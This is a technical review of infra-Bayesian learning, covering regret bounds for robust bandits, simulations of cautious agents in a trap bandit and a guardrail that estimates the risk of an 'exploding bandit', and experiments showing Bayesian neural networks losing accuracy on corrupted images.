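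Irreversible mistakes are harder to handle because the agent can't safely learn by making them. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says that guarantees for learning agents usually assume a reversible environment, and she treats actions that cause permanent damage as a separate question. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 per round, the other destroys the agent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Both levers guarantee only 0, so maximin ranks them equally. If doing nothing gives 0.1 per round, the agent will do nothing forever, which is safe but means it never discovers the good lever. The agent needs a safe source of information, such as the human demonstrator in Cohen's imitation learner, and the maximin rule doesn't provide one.

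## Theorems about infra-Bayesian learners: regret and computing cost

The agent in Aryal and colleagues' slot machine example pulled the second arm forever because it already knew how far each arm's payout could vary, so it had nothing to learn. Usually an agent doesn't know these ranges and has to play to find out which arm guarantees the most. Kosoy and her collaborators have proved limits on how much reward it loses while learning. In one case they have also shown that a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time.

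### The robust bandit game

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees what happens. In the textbook version each arm has a single fixed distribution of rewards. In a robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called an imprecise bandit, each arm has a credal set. Kosoy and Pathak describe the game as follows. An adversary starts by picking a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and the learner isn't told which hypothesis it is. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

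1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in that arm's credal set. It can pick a different one every time and can react to everything the learner has done so far.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from the distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets a reward r(x, y), which it can calculate because it knows the function r.

An arm's value is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows. Let V* be the value of the best arm. The learner's regret is then

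T × V* − (expected total reward).

The learner is therefore compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability that may vary between 0.6 and 0.7, and arm B does so with a probability that may vary between 0 and 0.9. V* is 0.6, so over 10,000 rounds the benchmark is 6,000.

With only a few arms, a simple learner is good enough. It plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a review of the theory, proves that this learner's average loss compared with the benchmark shrinks to zero. The adversary can't push A's average below 0.6 for long, except by luck. If B's average drops below A's, the learner switches to A and ends up averaging 0.6 or better.

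The learner may never discover the ranges. If B gives a reward of 0.8 in every round, the learner keeps playing B and never finds out that the reward could have been zero.

### An easier target than agnostic learning

The usual response to non-realizable problems is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a given class, judged by what actually happened. If B gave a reward of 0.8 in each of the 10,000 rounds, always playing B would have earned 8,000. A learner that earned 7,000 has an agnostic regret of 1,000, even though it earned 1,000 more than the robust benchmark.

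Agnostic learning thus offers a stronger guarantee under weaker assumptions, but the guarantee is often impossible to achieve. In bandit problems the regret grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of policies in the class and T is the number of rounds, so it is smaller than T only if T is larger than K. If the policies are the fixed settings of a controller with 20 dials of ten positions each, K is 10^20. Tasks with many steps can be worse. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point to a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Measuring regret against the best worst-case value avoids this exponential growth.

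A traffic example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows how the easier target is useful. Every day a learner sets how long the lights stay red and green at two intersections. The learner doesn't know the average number of leisure trips residents make. Residents split these trips between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict, such as the weather, the films showing and the light settings themselves. A hypothesis specifies the expected total number of trips but not how the trips are split.

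A slightly longer red light might send everyone to the beach, so the results of one setting may be a poor guide to those of a similar one. Agnostic methods for infinitely many arms need some regularity in how results vary between similar settings. The learner can still find settings that keep waiting times low for the worst possible split, because the total varies regularly even if the split doesn't.

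### Regret of order √T

For a large class of problems like this one, Kosoy gives a learner whose regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly √T, the average regret per round would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The class generalises linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. In the general class, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals 0.7". The adversary controls whatever the equations don't determine. No learner can improve on √T for the class as a whole, because it includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is already the best possible growth rate. In some cases where the best arm is clearly better than the rest, the regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

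The theorem covers equations but not ranges. Kosoy notes that hypotheses that only limit the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds. If the learner sees only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or doesn't constrain it at all. The learner therefore needs to see more than its reward, such as the number of trips on each road. The example with arms A and B avoids the problem only because it has two arms.

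Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to online decision-making in general, including tasks with many steps. They have in mind cases like a household robot, which can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well but can only give a set of probability distributions for what people will do. People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot's earlier actions.

Their algorithm chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help to tell hypotheses apart. It gets its predictions from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting the true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it had more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the total error in the odds is limited. If each round's error is measured on a scale from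 0 to 1, then with a million hypotheses and 99% confidence the total error is at most ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.01), or about 19, however long the run.

A prediction counts as correct here if it lies anywhere in the true hypothesis's credal set, so a market can keep overestimating rewards without contradicting that hypothesis. For example, if an arm's actual reward is 0.8 and the true hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7, the market can predict 0.9 forever. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards.

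For linear robust bandits, they improve the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. For tasks made up of separate episodes, they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. They don't address how long their algorithms take to run.

### The growing ellipsoid

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a learner that has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. It applies to a narrower class of problems. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), and the reward and the equations must be linear. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only just touch the edge of the outcome ball.

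The equations define a flat surface in the space of all combinations of an arm and an expected outcome. The learner isn't given this surface's location, and its observations are too noisy to show it directly. It therefore keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), initially tiny, that contains the combinations it currently treats as possible.

In the simpler of two versions, the learner finds the worst outcome in the ellipsoid for each arm and picks the arm whose worst outcome is best. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm instead. It plays the chosen arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

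This works because the ellipsoid stays close to the true surface, so it contains almost no outcomes that the adversary couldn't produce, though it may leave out some bad ones that the adversary could. An arm's estimated value may therefore be much too high but is never much too low, and the arm the learner picks has an estimated value of nearly V* or more. If the average lands inside the ellipsoid, the reward was about as good as the estimate, so the learner lost little. If it lands outside, the block may have gone badly, and the learner stretches the ellipsoid. Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only logarithmically.

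With a million rounds in blocks of 10,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, noise shifts a block's average by around 0.01, which adds about 10,000 to the regret over the whole run. Each stretch adds at most another 10,000. This is the T^(2/3) rate, leaving out constants and logarithms. The better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly deviate from what was expected, which lowers the rate to √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, and the two researchers revised them several times.

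The learner is pessimistic about what the adversary will do under a given hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It learns from playing an arm that the arm can go badly. Cohen's imitator instead asks for help whenever a leading hypothesis disagrees.

### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several modest generalisations are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would give efficient algorithms for many problems that computer scientists generally believe have none.

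One such change lets the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is the natural shape when an outcome is one item from a finite list, because the possible probabilities of the items form a simplex. Another lets the arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, such as a cube. The third lets the arm change the coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations.

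The proof for the cube uses MAX-CUT, the classic problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube stands for one way of dividing the points, so a network of 100 points gives a cube with 2^100 corners. Kosoy and Pathak choose the hypothesis so that an arm's worst-case value goes up with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm then means solving MAX-CUT.

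In this proof, choosing the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. In another construction, that choice is trivial once the hypothesis is known, because each hypothesis specifies a secret group of points and the best arm is that group. The learner's problem is still hard, because the adversary can show it the same network in every round, and that network is consistent with every group of the right size whose points are all linked to one another. To earn the full reward, the learner has to find such a group, which is NP-hard.

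These results concern the worst case. Programmers often solve typical instances of NP-hard problems well enough, but someone who wants a guarantee can't assume the instance will be typical. The results therefore lend some support to Greenblatt's doubt that anyone could run an infra-Bayesian world model of realistic size, although he had in mind far more detailed models than the ones in these results.

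### What the guarantee covers after a shift

The adversary can change the distributions at any time, so a distribution shift is one of its possible moves. If arm B suddenly falls from 0.8 to 0, the hypothesis that gives it a range from 0 to 0.9 is still true, and the guarantee of 0.6 per round still holds. It would hold even if B fell only once the learner relied on it. An ordinary bandit learner that assumes fixed payout rates has no such guarantee.

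If A's payoff falls to 0.2, the hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies. Another hypothesis in the class may still be true, such as the hypothesis that A's payoff is always at least 0.2, but it guarantees only 0.2. A designer could ensure that some hypothesis is always true by including one that allows anything, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing. When several hypotheses are true, the learner gets the best of their guarantees. Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner therefore also does well in environments that are not hostile, as long as the class includes hypotheses that describe those environments' good features.

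The guarantee also applies to the total reward over the whole run, so it is weaker after a shift than it sounds. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.8 per round for 10,000 rounds and then nothing, while A has averaged 0.6 whenever the simple learner tried it. The learner keeps playing B for about 3,333 more rounds, until B's average falls to 0.6. Its total reward is then 8,000 over 13,333 rounds, or 0.6 per round, so its regret is zero. A developer could limit how long the learner keeps playing B by restarting it every 1,000 rounds, but it would then have to learn everything again each time.

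An example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how useful a partial hypothesis can be and how much a surplus can hide. The example is a sequence of bits in which a bit is 0 if its position is divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, and 1 otherwise. About 61% of the bits are 1s. No finite-state machine generates this sequence. If all of a learner's hypotheses are finite-state machines, they give the sequence a vanishingly small probability, so the learner could make the same silly mistake every time it met the sequence and still have low regret on all its hypotheses.

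Suppose an infra-Bayesian learner's hypothesis is that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest could be anything. In the worst case, two-thirds of the bits are then 1s. If each 1 and each silly mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss, the guarantee limits its average loss to about 0.67 in the long run. The 1s in the actual sequence contribute 0.61, so the learner can make the mistake in at most 6% of rounds. The partial hypothesis nearly rules out the mistake, even though it describes the sequence only roughly. But if far fewer of the bits had been 1s, the learner could have made the mistake far more often and still met the guarantee.

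The review gives a humorous example of an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove. The agent finds a coin in its pocket, can't explain its good luck, and celebrates by touching the stove. A better class of hypotheses would explain the good luck, but nobody knows how detailed those hypotheses would have to be. The review concludes that the guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments are pretty weak, though somewhat better than the classical ones.

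### Why the theorems leave out irreversible mistakes

In the earlier two-lever example, one lever gives a reward of 1 per round and the other destroys the agent. If the agent has to pull a lever in the first round and picks the left one with probability p, it loses (1 − p) × T on average when the left lever is the good one, and p × T when the right one is. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more. No learner can have low regret in both cases, so theorists exclude such problems from the start.

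In robust bandits, the learner can't make an irreversible mistake. The credal sets never depend on its earlier actions, so the best arm guarantees V* in every round. The episodic tasks that Appel and Kosoy study start afresh after each episode. A more general theorem of Kosoy's, which the review reports, covers environments that don't restart, but it requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

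An optimistic learner discovers dangers by running into them, so the theorems apply best to systems whose individual mistakes do little lasting harm, such as a traffic controller that can cause, at worst, a morning of congestion.

### The distance to large models

The proven bounds only become informative after very long runs. In the smallest case that Kosoy and Pathak cover, with one-dimensional arms and outcomes and rewards between −1 and 1, their explicit bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the run passes about ten billion rounds. Better tuning would greatly reduce this number, and the learner may do much better than its bound. For episodic tasks, the bound depends on the cube of the number of states. With ten steps per episode, five actions and ten states, it becomes informative after about 500,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states, it takes about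 500 billion episodes, and language models are used in far more than 1,000 situations.

Large models also differ from these learners in the feedback they receive. A robust bandit learner observes the outcome of every round and can calculate its reward, so it keeps learning after a shift. The networks in the CoinRun experiment had stopped learning before the coin was moved. If they had kept learning from the true reward, they could have learned that running right no longer earned reward. The theorems are therefore most relevant to systems that keep learning from reliable feedback while in use.

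Someone also has to write the class of hypotheses. In the traffic example, a person decided that the total number of trips was stable and that the split was not. Nobody has done the same for the outputs of a language model, where it is unclear which regularities would hold when the situation changes. Kosoy and Pathak list more modest open problems. They ask which other hypothesis classes have efficient learners, and whether their techniques can speed up the algorithms for tasks with many steps.

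## Simulations of small agents with exact inference

A learner with a short list of hypotheses can compute its posterior exactly, so researchers can run it thousands of times and count its losses. The results cover short runs, where the proven bounds are uninformative, and they don't depend on how well a neural network approximates the posterior. Aryal and colleagues have simulated an infra-Bayesian agent this way, and Bengio and his co-authors have simulated their guardrail.

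### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Examples include bandits and a repeated Newcomb's problem.

An infradistribution has infinitely many members, so a program can't store them all. It only needs the corners of the set, because a reward's lowest value over the set always occurs at a corner. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the program only has to update the ones it has.

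The program also compresses the agent's history. If an arm pays either 1 or 0, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the program stores only the number of pulls N and the number of payouts R. Suppose a distribution gives weight cᵢ to the hypothesis that the arm pays with probability pᵢ. Its probability for any particular sequence with those totals is

Σ cᵢ × pᵢ^R × (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R).

At each step the agent applies the maximin rule to a list of candidate policies. The candidates can include policies that choose at random, unlike in Kosoy and Appel's theory.

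The first experiment tested the program by comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits. Both agents had the same hypotheses and the same uniform prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's belief consisted of a single measure, so taking a minimum over measures had no effect, and the theory predicts that the two agents' results will match. With the same random seeds, they matched exactly, which makes a gross programming error less likely in the later experiments.

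### Two arms that nobody can learn about

The second experiment uses the slot machine from earlier. An unknown mechanism changes the payout rates at every step, keeping arm 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, so its regret is highest when arm 1 pays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per step. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5 per step, when arm 1 pays at 0.3 and arm 2 at 0.8.

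The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one corner of the allowed range. Only one of the four corners, with arm 1 at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, makes arm 1 the better choice. A Bayesian who is certain of any other corner pulls arm 2 as well. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole range also pulls arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, because the average payout is then 0.6 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. The experiment shows, as they intended, that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply, but the Bayesian that performs badly is one that starts out certain of a false hypothesis and so can never update away from it.

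The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't have the lowest possible worst-case regret. Suppose another agent pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8 and arm 2 with probability 5/8, and the mechanism can't foresee the random draw. If arm 1's average reward is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4, the agent's expected regret per step is 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875. If the average rewards are 0.3 and 0.8, it is again 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875. No other case is worse. But this agent guarantees an average reward of only 0.3625, compared with 0.4 for always pulling arm 2. Maximin maximises the worst-case reward, so a designer who wants to minimise worst-case regret would need a different rule.

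### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

The third experiment is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor has accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). An agent that takes only the opaque box finds it full with probability α, so it earns 10α on average. An agent that takes both finds it full with probability 1 − α, so it earns

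11 × (1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α.

Taking one box is better when 10α > 11 − 10α, or when α is above 0.55. At 0.55 both choices earn 5.5, and so does any random mixture of them. The simulated agent switched from two boxes to one at this point, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible at every accuracy tested. The switching point depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would be 0.5005 with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000.

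An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes at every accuracy. With a perfect predictor, it earns $1, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns $10. The infra-Bayesian agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and learns nothing during the run. Each policy has a single expected reward, so taking the pessimistic minimum has no effect. The agent succeeds because the program lets the contents of the box depend on the policy, and any method that ranked policies with the same formula would do equally well.

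Aryal and colleagues concede that evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the state of the world, also recommends taking one box here, but argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems. They report that their method also finds the best policy in other problems with predictors, including Death in Damascus, where the agent tries to avoid the city Death expects it to visit. Some of these problems require the agent to choose at random.

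### The trap bandit

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to safety because the agent can both learn and suffer a disaster. Each run starts by randomly assigning one of two arms a 0.7 probability of giving a reward of 1, and the other a probability of 0.3. The world is also randomly set to be safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability is a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

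The regret figures imply that this catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 per pull. The trap then averages 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. This difference equals the smallest regret in the results for mostly risky worlds. The largest regret is 960, 100 times as much, so a run lasts 100 pulls.

All the agents start with equal weights on the two ways of assigning the payout rates. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no weights to "safe" and "risky" and judges each arm by whichever of the two is worse for that arm. Greedy agents pull the arm that currently looks best. Thompson agents draw one hypothesis at random from their posterior and act as if it were true.

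| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
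| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior says only 1% of worlds are risky. That Bayesian keeps pulling the trap until a catastrophe occurs, and each pull without one makes it slightly more confident that the world is safe. A catastrophe gives a reward of −1,000, which proves that the world is risky, so the agent stops, typically after 60 or 70 pulls. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, close to the 65% in the simulation.

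In both safe and risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the higher-reward arm once and avoids it for the remaining 99 pulls. In a risky world, it loses 9.6 in reward from that one pull. In a safe world, it loses 0.4 on each of the 99 pulls of the other arm, or 39.6 in total. The agent never learns that it could have done better, because the arm it keeps pulling behaves the same way in both kinds of world.

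The worst 5% of the agent's runs go much worse, with 15 or more pulls of the trap. The agent can identify the trap only by learning which arm pays more. If it pulls an arm and gets 1, the chance that this is the better-paying arm rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In a risky world, that arm is then worth 0.58 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.42 and the other is worth 0.42 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.58, so the agent switches. But the trap pays 0 on nearly a third of pulls. An agent that gets 0 from the trap on the first pull takes it for the harmless arm and pulls it again, and caution doesn't help until more results correct the mistake.

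### When a Bayesian avoids the trap

A Bayesian doesn't need to think that most worlds are risky to avoid the trap. Suppose it already knows which arm pays more and gives probability q to the world being risky. The better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q per pull, and the other arm is worth 0.3. The Bayesian avoids the better-paying arm when

0.7 − 10q < 0.3,

which means when q is above 0.04. An agent that planned for all 100 pulls would accept a little more risk, up to about 6%, because a catastrophe would at least tell it to stop. The disaster is so costly that a Bayesian with a prior of 10%, in a world where the right figure is 99%, would still avoid the arm once it knew which one paid more.

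The error in the experiment's 1% prior therefore matters only because it puts the prior below 4%. Both agents have the true world among their hypotheses, so realizability holds. Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with environments too complex for any hypothesis to describe, but the trap bandit tests only how an agent performs when its prior gives too little weight to the true hypothesis.

An infra-Bayesian designer faces a similar choice of numbers. Aryal and colleagues left the probability of a risky world completely open. If the credal set had instead contained every probability from 0 to 3%, the lowest value of the better-paying arm would have been 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and an agent that knew which arm paid better would have pulled it. With an upper limit of 5%, that value would have been 0.2, and the agent would have avoided the arm. So the designer still has to decide whether the upper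 limit is above 4%, even though no prior is needed.

Leaving the probability open greatly increases regret when most worlds are safe. The infra-Bayesian's median regret is then 99 times the greedy Bayesian's. Medians leave out the Bayesian's rare disasters, but the infra-Bayesian's average regret is also higher, at around 39 compared with around 7 for a Bayesian with a 1% prior. About 6 of that 7 comes from the 1% of worlds that are risky, where the Bayesian's regret averages about 600.

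One can also read the experiment as a distribution shift. Suppose developers set an agent's prior in an environment where 1% of worlds are risky, and the agent then moves to one where 99% are. The infra-Bayesian agent loses about 32 more per run than the Bayesian if there is no shift, and about 565 less if there is one. Its caution therefore reduces expected loss if the chance of such a shift is more than about 5%. But developers who thought a shift that likely could give a Bayesian agent a prior of about 6% for "risky", and it would avoid the trap too. The infra-Bayesian agent is most useful to developers who can't estimate the probability of a shift even roughly but have included the trap as a possibility.

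The title *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* is broader than these results support. In the two bandit comparisons, the infra-Bayesian agent beat Bayesians with badly chosen priors and matched or would have matched Bayesians with reasonable ones. Agents from robust reinforcement learning, an older field, also plan for the worst model in a set. Aryal and colleagues discuss that field as closely related but don't test such an agent, and it is the comparison I would most like to see in the trap bandit. They acknowledge that the program works only with small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to the length of the run. They leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks to future work.

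### A bandit that explodes

In the trap bandit, caution has to come from the agent's own decision rule. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., UAI 2025) instead tests several guardrails on an agent with no caution of its own, in an "exploding bandit".

The bandit has ten arms, each with ten features set randomly to on or off. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, an episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which models a business whose profits conflict with safety.

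The limit is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, about 4.1. At this limit, the chance of an arm exploding on each pull is about 2% if its average reward is 2, 13% if it is 3, and 45% if it is 4.

The agent sees every arm's features but not the hidden list. It starts with equal weights on all 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists and updates them exactly after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward, so an arm with an expected reward one unit higher is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen. Before each pull, the guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold. If it blocks every arm, the episode ends.

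Bengio and his co-authors ran 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. One guardrail used the true hidden list, to show how well a guardrail could do with perfect knowledge. The others used the Bayesian model average or one of the two cautious rules from the theorems.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true hidden list | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the model average |
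| Bayesian model average | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher, until early explosions cut it short |
| Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Few | Low, as with α near 0 |

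Even an agent with perfect knowledge can cause explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. To keep the risk for a whole episode below 10%, a developer would need a threshold of about 0.004. For a system that takes millions of actions, the threshold would have to be far lower.

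For middling values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the Bayesian model average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The cautious set should have the greatest advantage when a few hypotheses predict a disaster that the rest don't, as in the trap bandit. In this test, the hypotheses predict a range of rewards for each arm, so the average already reflects much of the danger.

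### Why the guaranteed setting blocks almost everything

The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so for 90% confidence the harm theorem requires α to be below about 0.0001. At that extreme setting, the guardrail rejects almost every arm.

Before the first pull, all 1,024 lists have equal weight, and with α this low they all stay in the plausible set. One of them makes every feature valuable. Under that list, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and about a 13% chance of exploding, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 forbids it. Only arms with two features or fewer pass, which is about 5% of arms. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms passes and the episode ends before the agent acts. The Bayesian model average allows arms with up to four features at this stage, and would end fewer than 1% of episodes on the first pull.

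The guardrail also prevents the agent from gathering the evidence that would make the guardrail less cautious. An arm's rewards provide information only about the features that arm has. If the agent may pull only an arm with two features, it learns nothing about the other eight, and most of the other arms remain forbidden. The data needed to rule out the most pessimistic hypotheses must come from another source. Bengio and his co-authors suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen's work, but the simulation doesn't include one.

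Another test measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion. An agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail, and explosions did not end the episode. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases. This is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024.

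For larger values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than guaranteed, but most of these successes came from arms that were not very dangerous. For arms whose true probability of exploding was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer who checked only the overall frequency of successes could therefore approve a guardrail that usually underestimates the risk of the actions that are most important to block.

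## Neural network experiments: accuracy on shifted data

The agents in the simulations had at most 1,024 hypotheses, so a program could evaluate each one. A neural network has a hypothesis for every possible setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and even a small image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of weights. The usual prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Researchers can't average over the whole posterior, so they average the predictions of a manageable number of networks, and the results depend heavily on how they choose those networks.

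### Three ways to approximate the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to drawing networks from the true posterior. It treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. The program gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in thousands of small steps, corrects for errors in the simulation, records the resulting position, and repeats from there. After enough repetitions, the recorded positions follow the true posterior. Each small step requires a pass through the whole training set, so HMC is practical only for research.

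Variational methods need much less computation. They approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjust the centres and widths to make the fit as close as possible. The approximation leaves out most of the correlations between weights and typically covers only one region of the posterior.

An ensemble covers several regions but only one point in each. Ordinary training with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, searches for the single setting with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. This is the regularised learner that Greenblatt meant. An ensemble is therefore roughly an average of several MAP solutions. Hybrids also exist, such as SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the settings that training passes through near its end.

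If a low-compute approximation to Bayesian averaging does well on shifted data, the reason might be the averaging itself or the ways the approximation differs from it. Researchers needed a good sample from the posterior to distinguish these explanations.

### A better approximation with worse results

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on networks of a realistic design, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they collected 720 networks. This took as much computation as over 60 million passes through the training data, enough to train about 120,000 ordinary networks at 500 passes each.

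On new images of the same kind as the training images, the HMC average was more accurate than both a single network and an ensemble of 50. CIFAR-10-C applies noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to the test images at five intensities. HMC was the least accurate method tested on these corrupted images, and at high intensities it was less accurate than even a single ordinary network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the ordinary network was right 69% of the time and the HMC average of 720 networks 44%, although the HMC average had been more than five percentage points ahead on clean images.

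A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), repeated the comparison with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks on MNIST and includes a variational method.

| Test images | Ordinary network (MAP) | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
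| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The problem also occurred without artificial corruption. On photographs of house numbers, Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST scored almost 20 points below both ordinary networks and ensembles. On a second set of natural photographs, Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 beat a single ordinary network, but an ensemble of ten was clearly better than both.

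*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the CIFAR-10 samples and found that separate HMC runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, which they shouldn't do if all of them had converged on the same posterior. HMC may therefore not have run for long enough, which is a good reason not to treat the exact figures as those of the true posterior. Insufficient running time is less convincing as an explanation of the failure, because the follow-up study found a cause that can be proved without running HMC.

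### The dead-pixel example

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value 0, so whatever weight connects it to the network gets multiplied by 0 and has no effect on any prediction. Call this weight *w*. The data are equally probable for every value of *w*. If the prior treats *w* as independent of the other weights, then

P(*w* | D) = P(*w*).

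The posterior for *w* is therefore exactly the prior, however many images the network trains on. Each network that HMC draws has a random value of *w*. The MAP solution has *w* = 0, because the prior is a bell curve centred on zero.

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments, and 100 of these dead pixels pick up random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The total they add to the input of one artificial neuron then has a standard deviation of

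√(100 × 0.1² × 3²) = 3.

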